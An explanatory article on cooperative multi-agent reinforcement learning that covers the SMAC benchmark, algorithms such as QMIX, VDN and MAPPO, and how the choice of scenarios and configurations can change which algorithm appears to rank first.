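# How configurable multi-agent benchmarks change what comparisons between cooperative reinforcement-learning algorithms can show

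## Cooperative reinforcement-learning algorithms and the benchmarks used to compare them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several such programs, called agents, act in the same world and share one reward. The usual examples of possible applications are robot swarms, self-driving cars and network routing.

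Researchers mostly test cooperative reinforcement-learning algorithms on games. Probably the most popular test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a collection of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A paper on a new algorithm typically reports how often its agents win each battle, next to the win rates of older algorithms.

### A small battle as a formal problem

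On the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which can strike only at close range. Zealots beat Stalkers in a straight fight, so the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating, letting the Zealots give chase, and killing them one at a time. A separate learning agent controls each Stalker, and the game's scripted AI controls all the Zealots.

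The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, write it as a tuple ⟨N, S, U, P, r, Z, O, ρ, γ⟩. On this map the parts are:

- N, the set of agents: the three Stalkers.
- S, the set of states. A state s records the whole battle at one moment, including the position, health and shield of all eight units and the time until each Stalker can fire again.
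- U, the actions open to one agent. A Stalker can move in four directions, stop, or attack any of five Zealots, and a dead Stalker can only do nothing. That makes 11 actions. A joint action **u** holds one action per agent, so the team has 11³ = 1,331 of them.
- P(s′ | s, **u**), the probability of each next state. The Zealots' script is part of P, since the enemy does not learn.
- r(s, **u**), the single reward that all three agents receive.
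- Z, the possible observations, and O, the rule that gives each agent its own. A Stalker observes units within a radius of nine, and can attack within a radius of six.
- ρ, the distribution of starting states.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent observes only part of the environment. If a teammate disappears from its observation, that teammate may be dead or merely far away. The agent's policy, πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), therefore chooses an action based on τᵃ, the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with and without a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. They found memory crucial for learning to kite on the map 3s_vs_5z, but agents did not need it on the easier map 3s5z.

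The team aims to maximise the expected discounted return, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]. By default, SMAC gives reward for damage and kills as well as for victory, but the benchmark's score counts only victories. The reward used in training is therefore a proxy for the score researchers use to compare agents, and a team that inflicts heavy damage but loses still receives some reward.

Training normally happens in a simulator, where the full state is available. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) lets the algorithm use that state and pool all the agents' observations during training, but each finished policy must run on its own agent's history alone. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they use the extra information available during training.

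### What the critic takes in: IPPO and MAPPO

IPPO and MAPPO are both versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy network to pick actions and a critic network to estimate how much reward should follow from the current situation. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse an action turns out than the critic estimated. PPO makes actions with positive A more likely and actions with negative A less likely, but limits the size of each change. It does this by maximising the average of min(kA, clip(k, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where k is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and "clip" keeps k between 1−ε and 1+ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and an action with positive A had probability 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further in that update.

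In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic takes in the same local observation as the policy, and nothing in the training uses the full state. Each agent computes its own advantage and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The agents are not fully independent in the version that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested, because they all share the weights of one policy network and one critic.

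Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) replaces IPPO's local critic with a centralised one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out that the critic only reduces the noise in policy updates and is not used after training, so it can take global inputs without breaking decentralised execution. SMAC's state vector omits some things that an individual agent knows, such as which enemies it can currently attack, so Yu and colleagues joined the state to the agent's own observation and made a further version with the duplicate features removed. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) distinguishes the two algorithms by the advantage they use, which is joint in MAPPO and local in IPPO.

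Yu and colleagues argue that giving the critic the full state makes values easier to learn, and that accurate values make policy updates steadier. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that a full state is also larger and may contain much that is irrelevant to the task, both of which can slow learning. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the battle.

### How the team value is built: IQL, VDN and QMIX

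The other three algorithms learn Q(τ, u), an estimate of the reward still to come if an agent with history τ takes action u. They have no separate policy network, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In a team, the reward depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. A network that scored every joint action would have to score 1,331 of them on 3s_vs_5z and about 10⁴² on SMAC's 27-agent map, and an agent with only a local observation could not use the scores anyway.

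In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns its own Q_a from the team reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are learning too, that environment keeps changing, and the convergence guarantee of ordinary Q-learning no longer holds. An agent also has trouble telling whether a poor outcome was due to chance or to a teammate's exploration. IQL is nevertheless a respectable baseline in practice.

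Value decomposition networks (VDN), from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), learn a team value that is the sum of individual values, Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ, and fit it to the team reward. Because the sum is largest when each term is largest, the agents can maximise Q_tot by each maximising its own Q_a independently. VDN does not use the full state.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) noticed in *QMIX* that this argument does not need a sum. It holds as long as Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises (∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a), a condition called monotonic mixing. QMIX enforces this by feeding the individual values into a small mixing network whose weights it keeps at or above zero. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the same rise in one agent's value can raise Q_tot a lot in one state and very little in another.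 After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

A toy game shows what the added freedom buys. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum fits. If the values for the first three outcomes are right, a sum has to put the fourth at 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained both algorithms on a two-step task that contains this game, and these are the values they learned for it:

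| Choices | True payoff | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B and A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN spreads its error across the outcomes and undervalues the best one, which pays 8. In the first step, one agent chooses between this game and another that pays 7 whatever the agents do. VDN undervalues the 8, so it chooses the game that pays 7, while QMIX chooses this game and receives the 8.

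Monotonic mixing also has a limitation. If the payoff for A and A rises from 0 to 2, each agent's better choice depends on the other's current action, because A is the better response to A and B is the better response to B. No monotonic mix of individual values can reproduce that table exactly, although QMIX still finds the payoff of 8. The risk is greater where a combined attack is rewarded but a lone attacker brings a penalty. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly warns that QMIX may not be able to approximate the true team value accurately in every problem. How much this reduces performance on a given battlefield has to be measured.

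### SMAC scenarios and how researchers score them

A scenario is one fully specified task, with its units, starting positions, terrain and opponent. Like 3s_vs_5z, every SMAC scenario has one agent per allied unit, limits each agent to local sight, and uses the game's scripted AI to control the enemy army, which is ordered to attack as the battle starts. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The score is the win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test battles without exploratory moves, ran each experiment five times independently, and recommended reporting the median. Each test battle is worth about three percentage points, which is why 96.9 per cent (31 wins) appears so often in published tables.

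The benchmark paper lists 14 maps and describes three kinds of scenario. In symmetric scenarios, the two armies are identical. In asymmetric scenarios, the enemy has the same sort of army with extra units. Micro-trick scenarios require a particular manoeuvre. On corridor, for example, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. The paper gives only corridor and 3s_vs_5z as examples of micro-trick scenarios and does not classify every map, so the grouping below is based on the armies.

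| Kind | Map | Learning team | Scripted team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same |
| Symmetric | 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| Symmetric | 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| Symmetric | bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same |
| Asymmetric | 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines |
| Asymmetric | 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines |
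| Asymmetric | 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines |
| Asymmetric | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots |
| Asymmetric | MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines |
| Micro-trick | 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler |
| Micro-trick | 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots |
| Micro-trick | 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots |
| Micro-trick | 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings |
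| Micro-trick | corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings |

Samvelyan and colleagues sort the maps into Easy, Hard and Super-Hard by how well their algorithms performed on them. The labels therefore reflect the algorithms of 2019 as much as the maps, and later algorithms win nearly every battle on most of the maps.

Several newer environments build on SMAC. One is *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which draws both teams' units and starting positions at random before each battle and uses ranges closer to those of the real game. *MUTE*'s experiments (2026) still use it, with each Terran unit having a 45 per cent chance of being a Marine, 45 per cent of being a Marauder and 10 per cent of being a Medivac.

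JaxMARL (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source library that runs both the simulated environments and the training on a graphics processor. Its 2024 conference version (Rutherford and colleagues) includes all five of the algorithms above.

SMAX is the library's StarCraft-like environment, which models units as circles on a plane and runs without the StarCraft II engine. Its dynamics and scripted enemy differ from SMAC's, so win rates on SMAX's 3s_vs_5z are not comparable with win rates on the SMAC map of the same name.

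### What a comparison is supposed to establish

A configurable environment builds its scenarios from a list of setting values, the configuration θ. (Many of the papers also use θ for network weights.) In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, the settings include the physics, the behaviour of the scripted units, and terrain such as lava, swamp and bush. Each θ gives a different Dec-POMDP. A shorter sight range changes O, a new enemy script changes P, new starting positions change ρ, and an extra agent changes almost every component.

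Let J(A, θ) be the expected win rate of algorithm A trained on configuration θ, where the expectation runs over training seeds (the random numbers that start each run) and over test battles. The advantage of A over a rival B is then

D(θ) = J(A, θ) − J(B, θ).

A fixed benchmark estimates J at a few chosen configurations, θ₁ to θ₁₄ in SMAC. Samvelyan and colleagues ask SMAC's users not to alter the maps, the enemy's difficulty or the time limits, so that results from different papers stay comparable. But researchers usually want to make claims about how D varies with θ. For example, "a centralised critic helps most when agents see little" means that D grows as the sight range shrinks and everything else in θ stays the same. Suppose A beats B by 90 per cent to 85 at a sight range of nine, and by 70 to 45 at a range of five. The gap grows from 5 points to 25, and this 20-point change is the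 interaction between algorithm and sight range. Averaging the win rates over both ranges would give A a 15-point lead and hide the interaction.

A few pairs of SMAC maps allow a nearly controlled comparison. The armies on 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z differ by one enemy Zealot, though positions and terrain may differ too. On 3s5z, Yu and colleagues report win rates of 96.9 per cent for MAPPO and 88.3 for QMIX, a lead of 8.6 points. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which adds the Zealot, MAPPO leads by 1.6 points when duplicate features are removed from its critic's input and trails by 19.5 when they are kept. MAPPO may cope worse than QMIX with being outnumbered, but these are medians over six seeds, and MAPPO's standard deviations on the harder map are 34.0 and 19.2 points, so the results are too uncertain to tell.

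Most pairs of SMAC maps differ in several ways at once. QMIX had the best overall win rate in the original SMAC experiments, but Samvelyan and colleagues report that on bane_vs_bane, IQL easily found a winning strategy while all the other methods struggled. Each side on that map has 24 units, mostly Zerglings and the rest Banelings, which blow themselves up. Any of these features could explain IQL's success, and no other map in the set changes just one of them.

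Algorithms with the same name can also differ between studies. On corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported 80 per cent for IPPO and 0 for MAPPO, taking the MAPPO figure from another group's work. Yu and colleagues later got 98.4 per cent from IPPO and between 98.4 and 100 from MAPPO on the same map. Because the map was the same, the disagreement must come from the implementation, the tuning or the training. Ellis and colleagues found the two algorithms nearly identical on SMACv2, while Rutherford and colleagues found MAPPO well ahead on SMAX. Those two results differ in code as well as in θ, and a study can attribute a change in D to the configuration only if it uses the same implementations of A and B at both settings.

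## How the choice of scenarios changes the ranking

In the original SMAC experiments, QMIX led on average across 14 maps. Samvelyan and colleagues counted it as the best algorithm on at most eight of them at any point in training, where "best" meant a lead of at least one test battle in 32. The overall ranking therefore depends on which maps go into the average, and many researchers run only some of the maps.

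### Fourteen maps or six

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, tested how much the choice of maps matters. They reanalysed the published data from the original experiments, which cover five training runs each of IQL, VDN, QMIX and COMA (an older policy-gradient method with a centralised critic) on each of the 14 maps. They compared the algorithms by the chance that a run of one beats a run of another, the share of runs that reach each score, and how quickly scores rise during training. Over all 14 maps, QMIX beat the other three in both final performance and speed of learning.

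They then repeated the analysis, using the same runs, code and statistics, on only six of the maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc. On these six, QMIX no longer performed better than VDN, and VDN learned from fewer training steps.

Six maps is an ordinary number for a paper in this field. Gorsane and colleagues describe their six as two easy, two medium and two hard, which is also a common mix. By the original labels, though, one is Easy (2s_vs_1sc), three are Hard and two are Super-Hard, so the list is weighted towards difficult maps.

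The original results suggest why QMIX's lead disappeared. QMIX and VDN were the two best algorithms on 5m_vs_6m, and both stopped improving. Both struggled on bane_vs_bane, the map that suited IQL. QMIX was the only algorithm to make meaningful progress on any of the five Super-Hard maps, and it did so on two, so a short list that omits those two maps removes much of its advantage.

### How leaving out a map can reverse a lead

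Suppose a researcher tests algorithms A and B on a list S of m scenarios. The average lead of A is

D̄(S) = (1/m) Σ D(θᵢ), summed over the scenarios in S.

An average over m scenarios gives each one a weight of 1/m and gives omitted scenarios no weight. Algorithm A leads algorithm B on every six-map list only if A has the higher average on the six maps where it does worst relative to B. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and a rule that takes two maps from each of the original difficulty classes still allows 600.

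A set of results from Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, shows the arithmetic on a smaller scale. They trained nine algorithms on five SMAC maps, among other tasks, and reported the highest average reward that each reached over five runs. These are the figures for VDN and QMIX, with the averages worked out from them:

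| Map | VDN | QMIX | VDN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 18.04 | 19.01 | −0.97 |
| 3s5z | 19.57 | 19.66 | −0.09 |
| corridor | 15.25 | 16.45 | −1.20 |
| MMM2 | 18.49 | 18.40 | +0.09 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 19.03 | 16.04 | +2.99 |
| Average of all five | 18.08 | 17.91 | +0.16 |
| Average without 3s_vs_5z | 17.84 | 18.38 | −0.54 |

VDN ranks above QMIX across the five maps, but the order reverses if 3s_vs_5z is dropped. Five runs were too few to separate the two algorithms on that map, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals are ±5.77 for VDN and ±2.87 for QMIX.

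Gorsane and colleagues showed that a misleading six-map list exists, but not how often maps chosen in good faith would mislead. The best evidence on that question comes from a neighbouring field. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared methods that train a single agent from recorded data. They drew random subsets of 57 continuous-control datasets, 2,000 at each of four sizes. A method other than the overall winner came first in 24.7 per cent of the ten-dataset subsets and 15.45 per cent of the twenty-dataset subsets. By searching the same random subsets, they also found, for each of three methods, a list of ten to twelve datasets on which it came first by a margin.

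Those percentages may not hold for SMAC, where the algorithms and the gaps between them are different. But the general effect occurs in more than one field. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found in *The Benchmark Lottery* that changing only the tasks could substantially alter the relative performance of algorithms on several widely used machine-learning benchmarks.

### Which maps researchers choose

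Gorsane and colleagues also surveyed 75 papers on cooperative reinforcement learning that conferences had accepted between 2016 and 2022. Many used a single environment, often SMAC. SMAC comes with 23 maps, 14 of which the benchmark paper lists, and papers typically reported results on only a few. No agreed subset existed, so authors could choose their maps after seeing the results. The survey can't show how many did, because readers see only the maps that authors report.

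The survey by Gorsane and colleagues also tracked the best win rate that any algorithm reached each year on 14 of the most popular SMAC maps. By 2021 it was at or close to 100 per cent on most of them and around 80 to 90 per cent on the few others. When two algorithms both win every battle on a map, the difference between them there is zero, which shrinks the average lead. If algorithm A leads B by 20 points on two maps and ties on six solved ones, its average lead is five points. Replacing one of the two maps where A leads with another solved map reduces that average to 2.5 points.

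High scores on familiar maps may also result from overfitting. Gorsane and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work on single agents, say an algorithm has overfitted to an environment if it does well there but poorly over the wider range of environments its designers care about. A win rate near 100 per cent on the benchmark doesn't show whether an algorithm has overfitted or is generally good.

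Published scores for the same algorithm on the same map also disagreed widely. The survey examined QMIX, the most popular algorithm in its sample, on MMM2. Differences in environment version and training length explained some of the spread, but scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other detail they reported. A researcher who compares a new result with a QMIX score copied from an earlier paper may therefore be measuring a difference in unreported details.

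*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC was still the most common environment by a wide margin. QMIX's scores still varied, and the spread had shrunk noticeably only on easy maps such as 8m, which newer algorithms solve easily. Researchers had improved their choice of maps by using fewer Easy ones. But Singh and colleagues warned that researchers still saved computing time by running only subsets of the maps, and that the resulting averages were misleading.

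Papers from 2025 and 2026 still choose maps in several ways. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) use the same eight maps. The second paper explains that its maps and recorded training data follow earlier work to keep scores directly comparable. *QSIM* (2026) uses maps meant to span a range of difficulty. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) follows the choices of closely related papers on agents that learn a predictive model of the game and practise inside it.

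| Paper | SMAC maps | SMACv2 maps |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* | 3m, 8m, 2s3z, 5m_vs_6m, 2c_vs_64zg | terran_5_vs_5, zerg_5_vs_5, terran_10_vs_10 |
| *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* | the same five | the same three |
| *QSIM* | 2s3z, 1c3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg, 3s5z, 8m_vs_9m, 10m_vs_11m, MMM2, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | in an appendix |
| Kaplowitz and colleagues | 8m, MMM, 2s3z, 2s_vs_1sc, 3s_vs_4z, so_many_baneling, corridor, 2c_vs_64zg | none in the main comparison |

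*QSIM* and *MA-JEPA* each use eight SMAC maps, but only 2s3z and 2c_vs_64zg appear in both lists. Difficulty labels also differ between papers. *QSIM* classifies 3s5z as hard, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues called it easy.

In the results of Kaplowitz and colleagues, removing one map reverses the ranking of two methods. Over all eight maps, an earlier method called DMAWM has an average win rate of 85.8 per cent, against 84.0 for MA-JEPA. Without the map 3s_vs_4z, MA-JEPA leads by 85.5 to 84.4. Neither ranking is reliable, because each figure rests on at most three training runs and DMAWM's runs on the corridor map have a standard deviation of 44.9 points. Kaplowitz and colleagues claim only that their method matches or beats the best comparison method on four of the eight maps.

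Their table also shows that a map can be uninformative because it is too hard for the training time allowed. They trained for 100,000 to 400,000 steps, while the most common training length in the survey by Gorsane and colleagues was two million. On 3s_vs_4z, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor, neither MAPPO nor QMIX won a battle. MAPPO led on three of the other five maps and QMIX on two, by 17 to 86 points.

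Other authors have moved partly or wholly to SMACv2. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three of its five-against-five maps, one for each of StarCraft's playable races. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, concentrate on hard and super-hard SMAC maps and put their SMACv2 results in an appendix. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2 and two less familiar sets of scenarios, one of which consists of four battles designed to make communication important.

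*Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) covers nearly 20 maps, while the six earlier papers it lists each cover between four and eleven. Covering more maps makes a lucky selection less likely. However, the paper keeps the old SMAC names for SMACv2 versions of the maps, so its "MMM2" score comes from a different task than the MMM2 scores in most other papers.

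SMACv2 randomises units and starting positions, which makes it harder for agents to win by memorising a sequence of moves, as they can on some SMAC maps. The ranking still depends on which scenarios are chosen. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), MAPPO ended with a higher average win rate than the paper's new method on a five-agent SMACv2 task, but a lower one on a ten-agent task. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the comparison method PPO-Mix generally did well on SMACv2 but failed on some of the older SMAC maps. Because a SMACv2 win rate is an average over many randomly drawn battles, an algorithm that wins with one mix of units and loses with another can get the same score as one that is mediocre with both.

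### Why a wider range of environments does not isolate the cause

One remedy is to test on several environments. Papoudakis and colleagues used 25 tasks and labelled each environment by its properties. The tasks fell into five groups: repeated matrix games, where one agent picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column; the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple movement tasks; SMAC; Level-Based Foraging (LBF), where agents on a grid collect food that may take several agents to lift; and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), where robots fetch and return shelves.

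| Environment | Tasks | What an agent observes | Reward | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 6 | everything | frequent | 2 |
| MPE | 4 | part or everything, by task | frequent | 2–3 |
| SMAC | 5 | part | frequent | 2–10 |
| LBF | 7 | part or everything, by task | infrequent | 2–4 |
| RWARE | 3 | part | very infrequent | 2–4 |

The rankings changed a great deal between environments. On Tag, an MPE task in which agents chase a fleeing target, QMIX had the highest reward of the nine algorithms, 31.18, compared with 18.52 for MAPPO. On the RWARE task Tiny 4p, MAPPO had the highest reward, 49.42, and QMIX got 0.30. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value-decomposition methods such as VDN and QMIX need sufficiently frequent rewards to learn.

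This reading is plausible, but moving from Tag to Tiny 4p changes more than the frequency of reward. Warehouse robots see only a three-by-three patch of the grid, receive larger observations, choose from different actions, and must complete a long sequence of steps before receiving any reward. Papoudakis and colleagues mention both the rare rewards and the large observations as possible reasons for the failure, but their results cannot separate the two because RWARE has both.

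A later study found that value-decomposition methods can succeed even when rewards are infrequent. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without an enemy team, including harder versions of LBF and RWARE. QMIX scored 0.94 on a foraging task with infrequent rewards, where collecting all the food scores 1. QPLEX, a later value-decomposition method, averaged 11.73 on a hard RWARE task with four robots, although the spread across its runs was almost as large as the average. QMIX still scored essentially zero on all three hard RWARE tasks, so something about the warehouse besides infrequent reward must contribute to its failure there.

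EMC, MASER and EOI, three newer algorithms that add artificial rewards to encourage agents to explore, had achieved leading results on SMAC or on a football simulator. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested them on a wider set of tasks, the three algorithms did significantly worse than standard methods on most of the benchmarks, even on tasks with infrequent rewards, where better exploration should help most. On the three largest foraging grids, for example, EMC scored at most 0.01, while MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO, scored between 0.52 and 0.78.

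Those results are good evidence that a lead on SMAC need not carry over to other tasks, but weaker evidence about why. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the settings that each newer algorithm's authors had recommended for challenging tasks, and did little tuning of their own. They report that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Still, settings chosen for SMAC may suit a warehouse task badly, and a poor score would then partly reflect the settings.

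No algorithm scored highest on every task in the wider set either. In Overcooked, a cooking game, MAPPO scored 280 in the Cramped Room kitchen and QMIX scored 0. In Cooperative Pong, where two paddles keep a ball in play, QMIX scored 199.57 and MAPPO 13.22. The two games differ in their rules, rewards and form of observation (agents receive images in Pong). A user with a new task would not know which result to rely on.

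Comparisons within one environment are more informative. Two of the foraging tasks used by Papoudakis and colleagues have the same ten-by-ten grid, three agents and three items of food, but in one an agent sees only two squares in each direction. With full sight, IPPO scored 0.98 and VDN 0.84. With restricted sight, IPPO scored 0.70 and VDN 0.90. Restricting sight therefore shifted the difference between the algorithms by 0.34 in VDN's favour. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on a third foraging task and kept its settings the same for these two, so different tuning for the two tasks does not explain the reversal.

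*Coordination Matters* (2026) contains a similar pair of scenarios. In its environment, STAT, agents divide up tasks on a grid. With three agents and six tasks on a 10-by-6 grid, MAA2C ranked seventh of nine methods by the team's task completion rate, with 0.329 against 0.340 for QMIX. With twelve tasks on the same grid, MAA2C ranked first, with 0.410 against 0.369 for QMIX. It is reasonable to conclude that the number of tasks changed the ranking. A comparison between Overcooked and Pong cannot show which difference between the games changed the ranking, however many runs it includes.

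Adding environments can make rankings less stable if the groups of tasks differ in kind. Omi and colleagues divided their 57 datasets by how the recorded behaviour had been produced, for example by people or by scripts. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average between these groups was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes, so the kind of task affected the rankings as well as the number of tasks.

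### The case for a fixed list

Fixed scenario sets became popular partly because they make it harder to design an environment that favours a particular algorithm. Samvelyan and colleagues complained that before SMAC, researchers often invented a new environment for each paper, and that some of these were too simple or were tuned to the algorithm being presented. With a public list of maps, researchers can't lengthen the agents' sight or weaken the enemy until their algorithm wins without breaking the benchmark's rules.

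A configurable environment gives authors back some of their freedom to choose scenarios. They can pick six maps from 23 in about 101,000 ways. If they can also adjust sight, terrain and unit strength, they have far more options and can describe almost any of them as a reasonable test.

Computing time is another argument for a fixed list. A single SMAC training run took Samvelyan and colleagues between 8 and 16 hours on the graphics cards of the time. Five runs of four algorithms on 14 maps make 280 runs, which would take roughly three to six months one after another. Testing every map at five sight ranges would multiply that by five. With a shared list, researchers can in principle compare a new algorithm with published scores and skip most of this work. The disagreement over QMIX's scores shows that such comparisons are reliable only when the implementation, version and training length match.

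Gorsane and colleagues favour benchmarks that test agents on new scenarios, but they recommend keeping fixed sets for some purposes and accept that randomly generated tasks can make small improvements harder to measure. When researchers use a fixed set, they want the environment's designers to specify a compulsory minimum list, with exact settings, so that researchers cannot pick maps to suit their results. Singh and colleagues object that a list chosen by hand reflects its designers' biases, and that it is hard to know which scenarios matter until researchers have overfitted to them.

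A compulsory list of all 14 maps would have prevented the reversal that Gorsane and colleagues produced, but would not have explained it. The six maps differ from the other eight in their armies, terrain and required tactics, and the data do not show which of these differences caused QMIX to lose its lead.

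## Checking whether a scenario requires the ability it is meant to test

SMAC limits each agent's sight, but a high win rate is not evidence that an algorithm copes well with hidden information unless agents need that information to win. A team might win a scenario labelled "partially observable" without remembering anything or coordinating, so researchers have to test whether the scenario requires these abilities.

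### When a fixed list of actions is enough

An open-loop policy takes only the time step and the agent's identity as input, so it replays a learned sequence of actions whatever happens in the battle. Such a policy can be optimal if the scenario always starts in the same state and each joint action in a given state always has the same result.

Suppose a version of 3s_vs_5z has no randomness, and a team of Stalkers wins it. From the starting state s₀, the team's joint action **u**₀ always leads to the same state s₁, where **u**₁ always leads to s₂, and so on until the last Zealot dies. If each Stalker then replays a list of the actions it took at each step, the team passes through the same states and wins again without observing anything. This holds even if the original team could see the whole battlefield, so agents with limited sight can match any win achieved with full sight.

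Randomness matters only if it changes what the agents should do. Suppose the enemy comes from the left or the right with equal probability, and the team wins only if it faces the right way. The best open-loop policy wins half its battles, while a team that looks first can win them all. If the enemy comes from the left 95 per cent of the time, an open-loop policy that always faces left wins 95 per cent of its battles, so looking first can add only five percentage points.

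### SMAC with the observations removed

Ellis and colleagues tested whether SMAC is random enough to require observation. They trained MAPPO and QMIX in two versions, with three seeds each. The normal agents received the usual observation plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their own identity. Both versions could use the full state during training. Open-loop QMIX ran only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

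On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, open-loop MAPPO did as well as normal MAPPO. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, the open-loop agents did much worse than the normal ones but still won often. Open-loop play failed with both algorithms on only four maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z), which do not include the kiting map 3s_vs_5z.

Three of those four maps were on the six-map list on which QMIX lost its lead over VDN, and the fourth was among the other eight. The two groups may therefore differ in how much they require agents to react to what they see, though nobody has shown that this explains the change in ranking.

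An open-loop success is stronger evidence than a failure. A win without observations shows that the map does not require them, but a loss may mean only that training missed a sequence of actions that works. On 2c_vs_64zg, for example, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX performed well. A researcher who had tried only MAPPO might have concluded that agents must observe the enemy to win there.

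The open-loop agents also still received some information about enemies through SMAC's list of currently permitted actions, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is in range. A policy that strongly prefers attacking will therefore start to shoot when an enemy comes into range, even though it hasn't observed that enemy. Some of the open-loop wins on SMAC may depend on this effect. Ellis and colleagues suspected the same effect in a later test that hides enemies from some teammates, and removed the list from that test.

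### Predicting QMIX's values with every feature hidden

The second test by Ellis and colleagues measured how much a normally trained QMIX team's values depend on what is happening in the battle. They trained three QMIX teams per map and recorded 12,288 battles with each team. They then trained a new network to predict the team value Q_tot at each step of those battles, with chosen features of the observations and the state set to zero. When every feature was hidden, the network could use only the time step.

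The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the average Q_tot.

| Map | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden | Open-loop play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6 | 5.1 | often won |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6 | 6.1 | often won |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8 | 7.2 | worked with QMIX only |
| corridor | 3.7 | 7.8 | failed |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1 | 8.7 | failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2 | 12 | failed |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14 | 21 | failed |

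Ellis and colleagues took the small errors as further evidence that SMAC does not require agents to respond much to events. The results roughly agree with the open-loop test, since hiding everything increases the error least on the two maps where open-loop agents often won.

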